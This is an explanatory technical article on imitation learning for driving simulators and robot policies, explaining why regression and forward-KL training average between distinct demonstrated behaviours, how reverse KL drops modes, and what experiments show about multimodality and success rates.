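# Imitating the full distribution of behaviour: why averaging policies fail in safety-critical simulation

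## What does it mean to imitate a whole distribution of behaviour?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program to imitate the recorded behaviour of people or other programs. Engineers use it when examples of good behaviour are easy to collect but rules for producing it are hard to write. Driving is a standard example. A car with sensors can record ordinary traffic all day, but a formula that weighs speed against comfort, safety and courtesy at every moment is very difficult to get right.

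Imitation learning can supply the other road users in a driving simulator. Companies that build autonomous vehicles test them in simulation because road tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. For these tests, the simulated traffic has to behave like real traffic. In their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) criticise popular simulators for using simple rule-based cars or replayed recordings, which miss much of the variation between individual drivers. To include this variation, a simulator needs drivers who differ from one another as real drivers do, and in the same proportions.

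### Learning from demonstrations

A state describes the situation at one instant. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a method from the autonomous-driving company Waymo for training simulated road users, builds the state from the map of lanes and pavements, the traffic lights, and the position, velocity and orientation of everyone on the road. An action is what a road user does in that state. In one version of Symphony, a 7-by-21 grid of accelerations and steering angles gives 147 possible actions.

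A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the person the learner is meant to copy, whom the literature calls "the expert" even if their driving is ordinary. A policy π(a|s) is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives an action or a probability distribution over actions for each state. Applying the policy at each step in a simulator produces a new trajectory, called a rollout.

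The simplest way to obtain a policy is behavioural cloning. It breaks the demonstrations into separate pairs of state and action and treats them as a supervised learning problem, much like labelling photographs: the state is the input and the expert's action is the correct answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

which means giving high probability to whatever the driver actually did. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, many implementations minimise the squared error instead, and where drivers differ this pulls the policy towards an average that perhaps nobody drove.

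### Open loop, closed loop and covariate shift

An early driving network shows how imitation can go wrong even when there is only one sensible thing to do. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a converted van. It took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image as input and produced a steering direction. Its training data came from about five minutes of a person driving.

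Suppose the network steers slightly too far to the right. In open loop, the engineer feeds it the images from the person's own drive and compares its steering with the person's. The next image always comes from the recording, so the error stays small. In closed loop, the network controls the van, so the same error moves the van to the right and the next image shows the road from off-centre. The person kept to the middle, so the training data contains no example of steering back. The network's output may well be worse there, which takes the van further out. This drift of a policy's rollouts into states missing from its training data is called covariate shift, and the growth of the errors along the way is called compounding error.

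Pomerleau used software to generate the missing examples. It made 14 more images from each original by shifting the view by up to 1.25 metres and rotating it by up to 6 degrees, then calculated the steering that would bring the van back on course. The van then drove at its top speed of 20 miles an hour. This method depends on knowing the right correction, which is simple geometry for a lone van on a path but much less obvious for a driver merging among five others.

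*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, drift can cause a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states to make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. For an eight-second rollout at ten steps a second, with one error per thousand steps, the bound is 6.4 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.08 if errors did not compound.

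Later theory is kinder to behavioural cloning, under conditions. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the last describes how the world responds to an action. Only the middle factor depends on θ, so the sum that behavioural cloning maximises is the log-likelihood of complete trajectories, up to a constant. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this to show that the distribution of the policy's rollouts approaches the expert's as demonstrations accumulate, even if the expert acts partly at random. If the policy uses one network for all time steps, longer rollouts need not slow this convergence. The result assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose.

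That goes a long way towards solving the problem of imitating a distribution when actions are discrete, but continuous actions are harder. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which every smooth, deterministic policy has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help. These problems are specially built and have a deterministic expert, and the same paper proves that plain cloning does well when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Recorded traffic is probably more spread out than the output of one deterministic expert, but how much that helps is an empirical question. Developers of traffic models still treat the drift as a problem. *Flow-ERD* (2026) traces it to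 training a model on logged histories and then running it on histories made of its own outputs.

### How a simulator starts a scene

Simulated agents are the cars, cyclists and pedestrians that the simulator models around the tested vehicle, whose safety the simulation is meant to assess. Most of the work discussed here leaves out camera images and represents each agent as a box moving over a map.

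*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical simulator. It takes the road layout from a recorded scene and places every road user according to the first second of logged motion. At each step after that, the models receive the current state and return an action for each agent they control, and the simulator computes the next state. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets up a public competition on this pattern. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of history and simulate the next 8 seconds in 80 steps, with up to 128 agents in a scene. The rules exclude models that generate all 8 seconds in advance, because their agents could not respond to the tested vehicle.

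Replaying the recording to the end would be easier, but it fails as soon as the tested vehicle departs from what the recorded car did. If the tested vehicle brakes earlier, the replayed car behind may run into it. Montali and colleagues note that replayed traffic therefore looks far more aggressive than real drivers. They find that agents instead give way too readily when they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its distance and relative speed to the car in front. Their standard for realistic agents is "matching the full distribution of human behavior".

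The recording can also set the agents' goals as well as their starting positions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses each agent's last logged position as its goal. If a car turned right in the recording, its goal is on the right-hand road, so the policy determines how to drive there but not whether to turn.

### Realism, coverage and distributional realism

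In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Igl, Shah and colleagues (2023) distinguish three senses of "realistic". An agent has realism if each of its trajectories could occur in the data. It has coverage if it produces every mode (a distinct way of acting in the same situation) at least sometimes. It has distributional realism if its behaviours occur as often as they do in the data.

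At a hypothetical junction, 70% of drivers go straight on and 30% turn right. Three models each produce 1,000 rollouts from the same approach road, and each rollout, taken alone, would pass for a human drive.

| | Straight on | Right turn | Realism | Coverage | Distributional realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded proportions | 700 | 300 | | | |
| Model A | 1,000 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Model B | 500 | 500 | yes | yes | no |
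| Model C | 700 | 300 | yes | yes | yes |

Model A's defect shows only across many rollouts. Even ten are not enough to establish it, because ten drivers in a row would all go straight at the real junction about 3% of the time. Model B would suit an engineer who wanted to make sure that the tested vehicle met a right-turning car, but it would mislead one who wanted to know how often that happens. A model that steered between the two exits and mounted the kerb would not be realistic at all.

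Matching the frequencies of behaviour exactly guarantees realism and coverage, but matching them approximately does not. If one driver in a thousand stops in the junction and reverses, a model that never does so is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet it has dropped a mode that may matter a great deal in a safety test.

The 70% is also less visible in real data than in the example. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) points out that each real recording is a single realisation of the world. A given car on a given morning either went straight or turned. The proportions appear only across many cars, and no two of them arrived at the same speed in the same traffic, so the learner has to generalise from similar states. Pooling too broadly can also cause errors. If the junction has a lane reserved for right turns, a model that sends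 30% of the cars in every lane to the right could match the junction's total but be wrong in each lane.

### Where the variety comes from

Part of the variety in demonstrations comes from differences between people. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, attributes 52 to 61% of the variance in its main driving measures to stable differences between drivers. The conditions the experimenters varied, such as the road layout and the share of automated trucks, account for 2 to 10%. These measures are matters of degree, like the time gap to the vehicle ahead, so they are little evidence of how much people differ in larger choices such as which way to turn.

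The remaining variance in that study lies within individual drivers. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) measures how much each driver's style varies from one occasion to another. It finds that some drivers vary a lot, while most mild drivers stay within a narrow range. Variation within a driver also includes free choices, such as going straight on to work on Monday and turning right to the shops on Saturday.

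Other variation in behaviour looks like choice only because the recording lacks its cause. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) point out in *IGDrivSim* that a driver may react to a horn that the recording car's sensors did not pick up, or fail to react to a cyclist whom the sensors detected but who was in the driver's blind spot. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of drone footage of traffic, which does not show the tail light of the car in front. In such data, some drivers brake and others do not in states that appear identical. A model can learn to brake in the right share of cases, but it cannot tell which ones. Grislain and colleagues show how badly imitation can fail as a result, using a maze whose exit is always visible to the expert but visible to the imitator only from close by. The expert walks straight to the exit, so the demonstrations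 contain no searching, and behavioural cloning never learns to search.

Chance events in the surroundings, such as the moment a light turns green, also make trajectories vary. The simulator supplies these events, and the policy has to respond when they happen.

These sources behave differently over time, so getting each single action right is too weak a goal. Suppose 30% of drivers are in a hurry and pass two side streets without slowing, while the other 70% slow down at both. Suppose also that all of them approach the second street at the same speed, so the two groups can't be told apart from the current state. A policy that chooses independently at each street, with a 30% chance of not slowing, has the right frequencies at both. But in 42% of its rollouts the driver slows at only one street, which no driver in the data did. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not apply here, because a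 policy that uses only the current state cannot represent a population of drivers with lasting habits. It would need the past as input, or some other way to keep each driver's behaviour consistent.

The object to match is therefore p(τ), the probability distribution over whole trajectories in the data. Igl and colleagues (2023) define the task as finding a policy that, when it replaces the unknown human drivers and runs in closed loop, produces rollouts with approximately the distribution p(τ). One plausible trajectory is a single draw from that distribution, and model A can produce any number of them.

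## Why does a learner trained on varied demonstrations produce an average?

Suppose that drivers come upon a stationary obstacle in the middle of a wide road. Half of them steer left around it and half steer right, and nothing in the recorded state shows which way a given driver will go. Let −1 stand for the usual swerve to the left and +1 for the usual swerve to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each because some people swerve harder than others. Any value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. The distribution of actions in the data is then

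$$p(a)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(a;-1,\,0.1^2)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(a;1,\,0.1^2),$$

where N(a; μ, σ²) is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Behavioural cloning with squared error learns from this data to steer at 0, which no driver did and which causes a crash.

### Squared error and the conditional mean

For a given state s, let f(s) be the network's output and m(s) = E[a | s] the average of the drivers' actions there. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

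$$\mathbb E\big[(a-f(s))^2\mid s\big]=\mathbb E\big[(a-m(s))^2\mid s\big]+\big(m(s)-f(s)\big)^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right measures how much the drivers differ and does not depend on f. The other term is zero when f(s) = m(s). The conditional mean therefore minimises squared error, however the actions are spread around it.

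At the obstacle, steering at 0 has an expected squared error of 1.01. Steering at +1, as half of the drivers did, has 2.01, because it gives a squared error of about 4 for everyone who went left. Uneven proportions only move the average. If 70% of drivers go right, the output is 0.4, which still hits the obstacle. If 90% go right, the output is 0.8, which clears the obstacle, but by less than almost all of the drivers who went right. The minority has then pulled the output away from the majority's behaviour without causing an obvious failure.

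A network that outputs a probability distribution can have the same problem. A common choice is a Gaussian whose mean μ(s) comes from the network and whose standard deviation σ the engineer fixes in advance. The negative log-likelihood of a recorded action is

$$-\log \mathcal N(a;\mu(s),\sigma^2)=\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

With σ fixed, only the squared-error term of the Gaussian log-likelihood depends on the network, so maximizing the likelihood is the same problem as least-squares regression.

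If training also adjusts σ, the best Gaussian matches the mean and variance of the data, which here are 0 and about 1. Its most likely action is therefore 0, which hits the obstacle, so a simulator that always took that action would crash every time. A simulator that sampled from the Gaussian would crash 38% of the time, compared with about three times in ten million for the recorded drivers.

Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, ran small experiments with varied demonstrations. When they drew the demonstrated actions from two bell curves centred on −1 and +1, behavioural cloning learned to output −0.07, close to the midpoint. They also trained it to move a point from the bottom left corner of a square. It earned a reward of 758 when trained on 1,000 demonstrations of going to the top left corner, and 779 when trained on 1,000 of going to the bottom right. Trained on both sets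 together, it earned 0.22. The average of the two directions is the diagonal, which leads to a block in the middle of the square, and touching the block ended the episode.

The same paper shows that bad data can also have this effect. A simulated hopping robot scored 631 after cloning 200 expert trajectories, but only 10 after Hudson and colleagues added 100 trajectories of random actions. The random actions shifted the mean action but did not change the most common one.

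The derivation assumes many drivers in exactly the same state, which real recordings lack. A network large enough to memorise its data could in principle output −1 for one recorded car and +1 for the next, but its output would then have to jump between the two for tiny changes in speed or position. Networks usually learn smoother functions, so in practice they average over similar states.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

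Training can also be seen as an attempt to make two distributions alike. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[\log p(a)-\log q(a)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters. If p is the fixed data distribution and q is the model being trained, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) defines KL(p‖q) as the forward divergence and KL(q‖p) as the reverse.

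Behavioural cloning minimises the forward divergence, KL(p‖q). Because log p(a) does not depend on the model, reducing this divergence means raising the average log-probability of the recorded actions under the model, which is the cloning objective.

The table gives both divergences, in nats, for four models of the drivers at the obstacle.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
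|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad average | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Narrow average | 0 | 0.1 | 49 | 43 |
| Right only | 1 | 0.1 | 99 | 0.69 |
| Both swerves, half each | −1 and 1 | 0.1 around each | 0 | 0 |

The forward divergence averages over the recorded drivers. Those who went left are 20 standard deviations from the centre of the right-only model, so each contributes about 20²/2 = 200 nats. They make up half of the data, so the total is near 100 nats. The broad average has a very small divergence because it gives every recorded action a reasonable density. It also puts a lot of probability on the obstacle, but as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out, the forward divergence has no explicit mechanism for suppressing probability where the data has little. The only penalty is indirect, because probability placed on the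 obstacle is not available for the swerves.

The reverse divergence averages over the model's own actions. When the broad average generates a 0, the penalty for that action is about 48 nats, because the data's density there is almost zero. The right-only model never generates such an action. Its divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because it puts all of its probability where the data has half. A left-only model would have the same divergence. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows these two local minima in a similar example, and the starting point of training can decide which one the model ends up in.

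This is why the literature calls the forward divergence mode-covering and the reverse mode-seeking. A low forward value requires some probability on every mode. A single bell curve can only do that by covering both modes and the gap between them, so forward KL is also called mean-seeking. Fixing the standard deviation at 0.1 doesn't move the minimum away from the obstacle, because forward KL is 49 nats for the narrow average and 99 for either swerve.

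One practical reason cloning uses the forward direction is that it requires only samples from p, which the demonstrations provide. The reverse direction requires the data's density at whatever action the model proposes. There is no known formula for this density, such as how likely a human driver is to steer at 0.3, so methods that minimise the reverse divergence have to estimate it.

### Ke and colleagues' account of imitation methods

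Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, used these properties to explain why quite different imitation methods fail in similar ways. Their motivating example is an expert who passes a tree on the left or right with equal probability. They treat imitation as matching the learner's distribution over trajectories to the expert's, and measure the mismatch with an f-divergence. This applies a convex function f to the ratio u of the expert's probability to the learner's for each trajectory, then averages the results over the learner's trajectories. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse.

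Ke and colleagues show that behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the policy against a second network trained to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, minimises an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their equal mixture. They also connect DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert labels the states that the learner visits, to a third measure, total variation.

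The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two KL directions. At the obstacle it is about 0.40 for the broad average and 0.22 for the right-only model, so of the two it favours the model that picks a side. A small experiment in the same paper shows that it does not always favour picking a side.

The experiment is a bandit, meaning a problem with a single state and a single choice. There are three actions, a, b and c. The expert picks a and b half the time each and never picks c. The learner may use only three policies. Policy A always picks a, policy B always picks b, and policy M picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. Ke and colleagues computed the exact divergences and found that forward KL and Jensen–Shannon are both lowest for M, while reverse KL is lowest for a policy that sticks to one of the expert's actions. The numbers are easy to reproduce:

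| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always a) | infinite | 0.216 | 0.69 |
| M (mixes a, b and c) | 0.58 | 0.184 | infinite |

Policy A has an infinite forward divergence because it gives no probability to b, which the expert uses. Policy M has an infinite reverse divergence because it sometimes picks c, which the expert never does. If M picked c more often, its Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise, and it would exceed A's once c made up more than half of M's choices. A learner choosing between A and M to minimise Jensen–Shannon divergence would therefore choose M even if almost half of M's choices were c.

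In the other small experiment, the expert travels through a 3-by-3 grid and goes round an undesirable central square on either side. The learner chooses a direction in each square, and random noise sometimes changes its movement. The learner trained with reverse KL again followed one of the expert's routes. Those trained with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon chose "up", which lies between the routes and which Ke and colleagues class as unsafe.

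The search in both problems covered every available policy, so the average was the best policy by that measure and not a result of poor training. This evidence comes only from toy problems, though. The larger experiments, with simulated robots, used demonstrations from an expert with a single mode, so they did not test for averaging.

### The loss and the model class together

The common summary "forward KL averages and reverse KL drops modes" applies only when the learner cannot represent the full distribution of demonstrations. In the table for the obstacle, the model with both swerves has zero forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence. A learner that could represent that model would have no reason to average or to pick a side, whichever of these losses it minimised. In the bandit, a policy that picked a and b half the time each would also have had zero divergence by every measure,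 but it was not one of the three available policies.

Ke and colleagues state this condition when they introduce the choice of divergence as a question about how a policy should fail if its class, such as Gaussians with fixed variance, makes a perfect match impossible. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) makes the general point that the two KL directions have the same minimum over all distributions and differ only when the search is restricted. Its example fits two Gaussians to data with four peaks. Minimising forward KL places each Gaussian between two peaks, while minimising reverse KL places them on two of the peaks and ignores the others. Averaging can therefore happen with more than two modes, and a model with too few components can average within groups of modes and still look varied.

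The averaging at the obstacle thus comes from the loss combined with a restricted model class. A single Gaussian has only one peak, and regression is even more restricted because it puts all its probability on one action. A policy that assigns a separate probability to each cell of a grid of actions, like the version of *Symphony* with 147 actions, can minimise the same forward KL without averaging, by putting half its probability on a left swerve and half on a right one.

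If the policy is still a single narrow bell curve, training it with reverse KL instead of forward KL stops it from hitting the obstacle, but it will then always pass on the same side. Only a richer class of policies can pass on both sides in the right proportions.

The choice of loss can still matter for a large network, though less than it does for a single Gaussian. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), which studies small language models trained to match larger ones, notes that the two directions of the KL divergence are equivalent only if the model class is rich enough and training reaches the exact optimum, and says that training rarely does so in its setting. Limited data is another obstacle, because the training set may contain only a handful of examples of a rare mode.

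### Four navigation tasks with known modes

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* on tasks where they knew every mode in advance. In each task, a point moves across a unit square with obstacles. Each task has 1,000 demonstrations, divided evenly among the modes. The policy predicts the whole 60-step path from a single image of the starting position, obstacles and goals, so it cannot correct itself on the way.

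The tasks differ in how many modes they have and how these are arranged. Circle has two routes around obstacles. Sequential has two left-or-right decisions in a row, which makes four routes. In Radial, 16 routes lead from the same start to 16 goals spaced evenly around it, with obstacles between neighbouring directions. In Corridor, 16 routes share a start and an end but pass through separate gaps. A path succeeds if it touches no obstacle, ends within 0.1 of a valid endpoint and, to rule out short cuts, is at least 80% as long as the average demonstration.

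The regression policy outputs one path for each image. The seven other models use latent variables or methods that turn random noise into actions, so they can output different paths for the same image. Coverage here is the share of modes that a model reached in at least one successful rollout.

| Task | Modes | Success of regression | Success of the other models | Coverage of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
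| Circle | 2 | 0% | 57–100% | 60–100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 0% | 67–96% | 67–100% |
| Corridor | 16 | 0% | 40–52% | 94–99% |
| Radial | 16 | 0% | 34–52% | 97–100% |

The regression policy never succeeded, and its paths ran between the valid routes. All the policies used the same type of image encoder and the same data, and the regression network's decoder matched those of the latent-variable models in depth and width, so its size was probably not the problem. The zero success rate comes from many rollouts over three training runs, but a deterministic policy that sees the same layout each time will keep producing the same path, so the number of rollouts adds little evidence. The same result on four differently shaped tasks is better evidence.

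The link to the conditional mean is complicated by the fact that Datres and colleagues use absolute error instead of squared error for most of their latent-variable models, and apparently for regression too. The median minimises absolute error. With two equal modes, every point between them gives about the same expected error, so the policy can still end up in the gap. With a 70/30 split, the median falls inside the larger mode, and the policy would always go right at the obstacle. Changing from squared to absolute error can therefore replace averaging with mode dropping. This effect would not appear in the four tasks, because their modes are balanced.

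Variety in a dataset causes harmful averaging only when demonstrators act differently in the same state. Datres and colleagues also estimated the number of modes in five widely used sets of robot demonstrations by comparing what demonstrators did next from similar states, and their estimates were between 1.0 and 1.25. In one of the tasks, a robot has to push two blocks to two targets and may start with either block. A policy trained by regression reached 1.99 of the 2 goals on average, and the order in which it pushed the blocks varied about as much as two equally common orders would. The blocks start in different places each time, and their positions probably determine which one to push first.

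### Averages, bridges and missing modes

On Corridor and Radial, the models other than regression reached nearly every mode, yet about half or more of their paths failed. Many of the failed paths lay between valid routes. Datres and colleagues use the term "bridge mass" for the probability that a policy assigns outside every mode. One of their models had a bridge mass of 59% on Corridor and 53% on Radial, but close to zero on Circle and Sequential.

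Bridges arise because these models pass random noise through a continuous function to produce a path. If one noise value produces the left route and another the right, some of the values between them must produce paths in the gap. The more steeply the function crosses the gap, the fewer noise values land there. Datres and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between keeping the function from being too steep and keeping paths out of the gap, and that it gets worse with more modes and wider gaps.

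A policy can also lose modes altogether. All three failures occurred in the paper's experiment with a real surgical robot, which had to grasp a model of bowel tissue on either side of a sensitive area without touching that area. The data contained 45 demonstrations for each side, and every policy had 20 attempts. The diversity column is in bits, where 1 means the policy used both sides equally and 0 means it did not use both.

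| Policy | Diversity | Attempts into the sensitive area | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Latent variables, version 1 (Sinkhorn-CWAE) | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Latent variables, version 2 (KL-CVAE) | 0.88 | 2 | 17 |
| Latent variables, version 3 (MMD-CWAE) | 0.98 | 3 | 13 |
| Generation from noise (Act-Flow) | 1.00 | 1 | 19 |

Regression headed straight for the sensitive area every time. Frequent replanning might have helped, since a small drift to one side can leave a robot where only one route makes sense. In the paper's standard set-up, the robot replanned after every two actions, which was evidently not enough. MMD-CWAE used both sides almost equally but still entered the area three times. Sinkhorn-CWAE used only one side, yet it succeeded as often as KL-CVAE, which used both. Twenty attempts are too few to rank policies with similar scores, but the comparison shows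 that a policy's success rate may not reveal that it has lost half the demonstrated behaviour.

Reverse KL gives only a small penalty for dropping a mode. If a learner drops a mode that accounts for a share w of the data and reproduces the rest perfectly, the divergence is −ln(1 − w) nats. This is 0.69 nats if the mode accounts for half of the drivers, and 0.001 if it accounts for one driver in a thousand.

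A dropped mode is also hard to recover. Consider a policy that computes a score for each of a few discrete actions and converts the scores into probabilities. If the data gives action i the probability pᵢ and the policy gives it qᵢ, the slopes of the two divergences with respect to its score are

$$\text{forward: } q_i-p_i,\qquad \text{reverse: } q_i\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big),$$

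as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* derives. Suppose that half of the drivers turn left and the policy does so 1% of the time. The forward slope then has a size of 0.49 and the reverse slope about 0.05. If the policy turns left once in 10,000 times, the forward slope is 0.5 and the reverse slope 0.0009, so training on the reverse divergence does very little to bring the left turn back.

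## When is one good behaviour enough, and when is the whole distribution needed?

In the tissue-grasping experiment by Datres and colleagues, a policy that grasped the tissue from only one of the two sides still succeeded in 85% of attempts. This did not hurt task performance because the two grasps were equally good, but the missing side would matter if the aim were to reproduce how people approach the tissue.

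### One valid way to do a task

Engineers usually judge a robot policy by its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the task. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, argue that this makes control different from generating images or text. An image generator should produce varied pictures, but a robot only needs some action that leads to a good result. They tested whether robots perform better with policies that represent a whole distribution of actions.

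Pan and colleagues compared regression with flow policies. A flow policy turns random noise into an action in several small steps, with a neural network giving the direction of each step. They suspected that flow policies had an advantage in earlier comparisons because they used better networks, so they used identical networks for both methods. To turn a flow network into a regression network, they set its noise and step counter to zero and trained it to minimise squared error.

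Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a few of the 28 benchmarks, whose inputs ranged from exact object positions to camera images and written instructions. In LIBERO, a collection of 130 tasks, flow succeeded in 81.6% of attempts on the hardest group and regression in 78.0%. On the group about spatial relationships, regression succeeded in 97.2% of attempts and flow in 95.8%. The choice of network usually mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

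The gap between flow and regression was clear only on tasks that need high precision. For example, in Tool-Hang, which requires a very exact insertion, flow succeeded in 78% of attempts and regression in 58%. Pan and colleagues tested whether multimodal demonstrations could explain this gap.

In one test, they drew 64 actions from the flow policy in each state and had the robot carry out their mean. At the obstacle in the road, this would cause a crash every time. On the robot tasks, it cost between two and four percentage points compared with ordinary random sampling:

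| Task | Noise fixed at zero | Random noise | Mean of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block onto a target) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (complete several kitchen jobs in any order) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

In another test, Pan and colleagues removed the variety from the demonstrations. They ran a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that it always took the same action in the same state, and used the results as new demonstrations for Tool-Hang. Flow trained on these succeeded in 72% of attempts and regression in 64%. Flow was still ahead with no modes to capture, so something else must give it part of its advantage. But the gap fell from 20 points to 8, so variety in the human demonstrations may explain some of it. Pan and colleagues accept that some hidden multimodality may be present.

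Pan and colleagues think most of the advantage comes from computing the action in several steps, with a training target for each step and noise added during training. To test this, they built a policy that predicts an action and then corrects it once. It gives a single action for each state, so it cannot represent a distribution, yet it succeeded in 80% of attempts at Tool-Hang. Versions with only the noise or only the second step reached 54%. The two-step policy and flow both stayed closer to plausible expert actions after the robot had drifted off course, but they could not explain why.

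*Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with two large pretrained robot models. The researchers replaced each model's final layer with one that outputs a single bell curve for the robot's movements, and ran 2,500 attempts at 50 simulated household tasks. Success fell from 58.2% to 57.6% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and from 23.1% to 21.9% for GR00T N1.5. Always using the mean movement gave 56.6% and 19.7%.

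However, using the mean halved the success rate on multi-step tasks that GR00T had seen in training, from 15.4% to 7.8%. Sampling from the bell curve instead raised it to 11.8%. A bell curve has only one peak, so this partial recovery required only randomness around one way of acting, not several modes.

### How many modes robot demonstrations contain

These results would be unsurprising if the demonstrations had only one mode in most states. Modes are hard to count, since two demonstrators may act differently just because their robots were in slightly different positions. For each state they examine, Datres and colleagues take at most one similar state from each of the other demonstrations, along with the next 10 or 30 actions. To account for the differences in position, they fit a mixture of bell curves to the states and actions together, work out the distribution of actions for the exact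 state in question, and count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the probability.

On the navigation tasks with 16 known routes, the method gave estimates of 15.9 to 16.0. The averages for robot demonstrations were much lower:

| Demonstrations | Modes per state, next 10 actions | Modes per state, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
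| Pushing two blocks | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

Tissue grasping is the exception because Datres and colleagues designed it with two approaches. The estimate over 30 actions is slightly above the true number, while the estimate over 10 is too low, probably because the two approaches don't separate clearly in so short a time. Tissue grasping is also the task where regression scored 0%. On the other datasets regression was competitive, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' results.

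The average number of modes per state can be close to one even when some states involve important choices. If one state in twenty has two modes and the rest have one, the average is 1.05. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *MARS Policy* with a navigation task in which the demonstrators' routes divide at junctions but are nearly the same everywhere else. They designed a policy that uses more noise where the demonstrators' next actions vary more. Driving is probably similar, with long stretches of following the lane and occasional decisions about who goes first.

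The 2.5% threshold is sensible for robot tasks, where a tiny peak is probably an error in the fit, but in traffic it would hide any behaviour shown by one driver in a hundred.

### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose that a policy uses mode k with probability qₖ and that its attempts in that mode succeed with probability rₖ. Its success rate is

$$J=\sum_k q_k r_k.$$

If every mode works equally well, J doesn't depend on the proportions qₖ. If one mode works better than the others, J is highest when the policy uses only that mode. A success rate therefore doesn't reward matching the demonstrators' proportions, and it can reward dropping modes.

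Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, show both effects. They trained diffusion policies, which also turn noise into actions step by step, on a version of Push-T in which the block has to make a half-turn. Clockwise and anticlockwise pushes are equally good, and pairing every demonstration with its mirror image kept them equally common throughout training. Even so, each policy's more common direction accounted for an average of 97.6% of its rollouts, and eight of the ten policies went the same way in all 50. The more common direction differed from one training run to another.

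A change to the training method reduced the preferred direction's share to 65%. The score, which measures how well the block covers the target, barely changed, from 95.2% to 95.4%. An engineer who looked only at the score could not have known which policy favoured one direction more strongly.

In another task, the robot could rotate an object in four ways, but the ordinary policy used only three. The changed method restored the fourth, but those attempts succeeded only 40% of the time, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%. These figures are rough because they come from a few dozen rollouts. Still, anyone choosing between the two policies by success rate would have picked the one that never used the fourth way.

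Pan and colleagues and Saied and colleagues tested for distinct modes by sampling from trained policies. In Push-T, Pan and colleagues placed the robot where it could equally well go left or right, and all of the flow policy's samples went to one side. They treat this as evidence that distinct modes are absent, but a policy that has dropped a mode would give the same result, and averaging its actions would do little damage. The tests are good evidence that these policies do not need several modes to succeed, but weak evidence about how many modes the demonstrators had. They also do not test whether a policy can reproduce the demonstrators' proportions.

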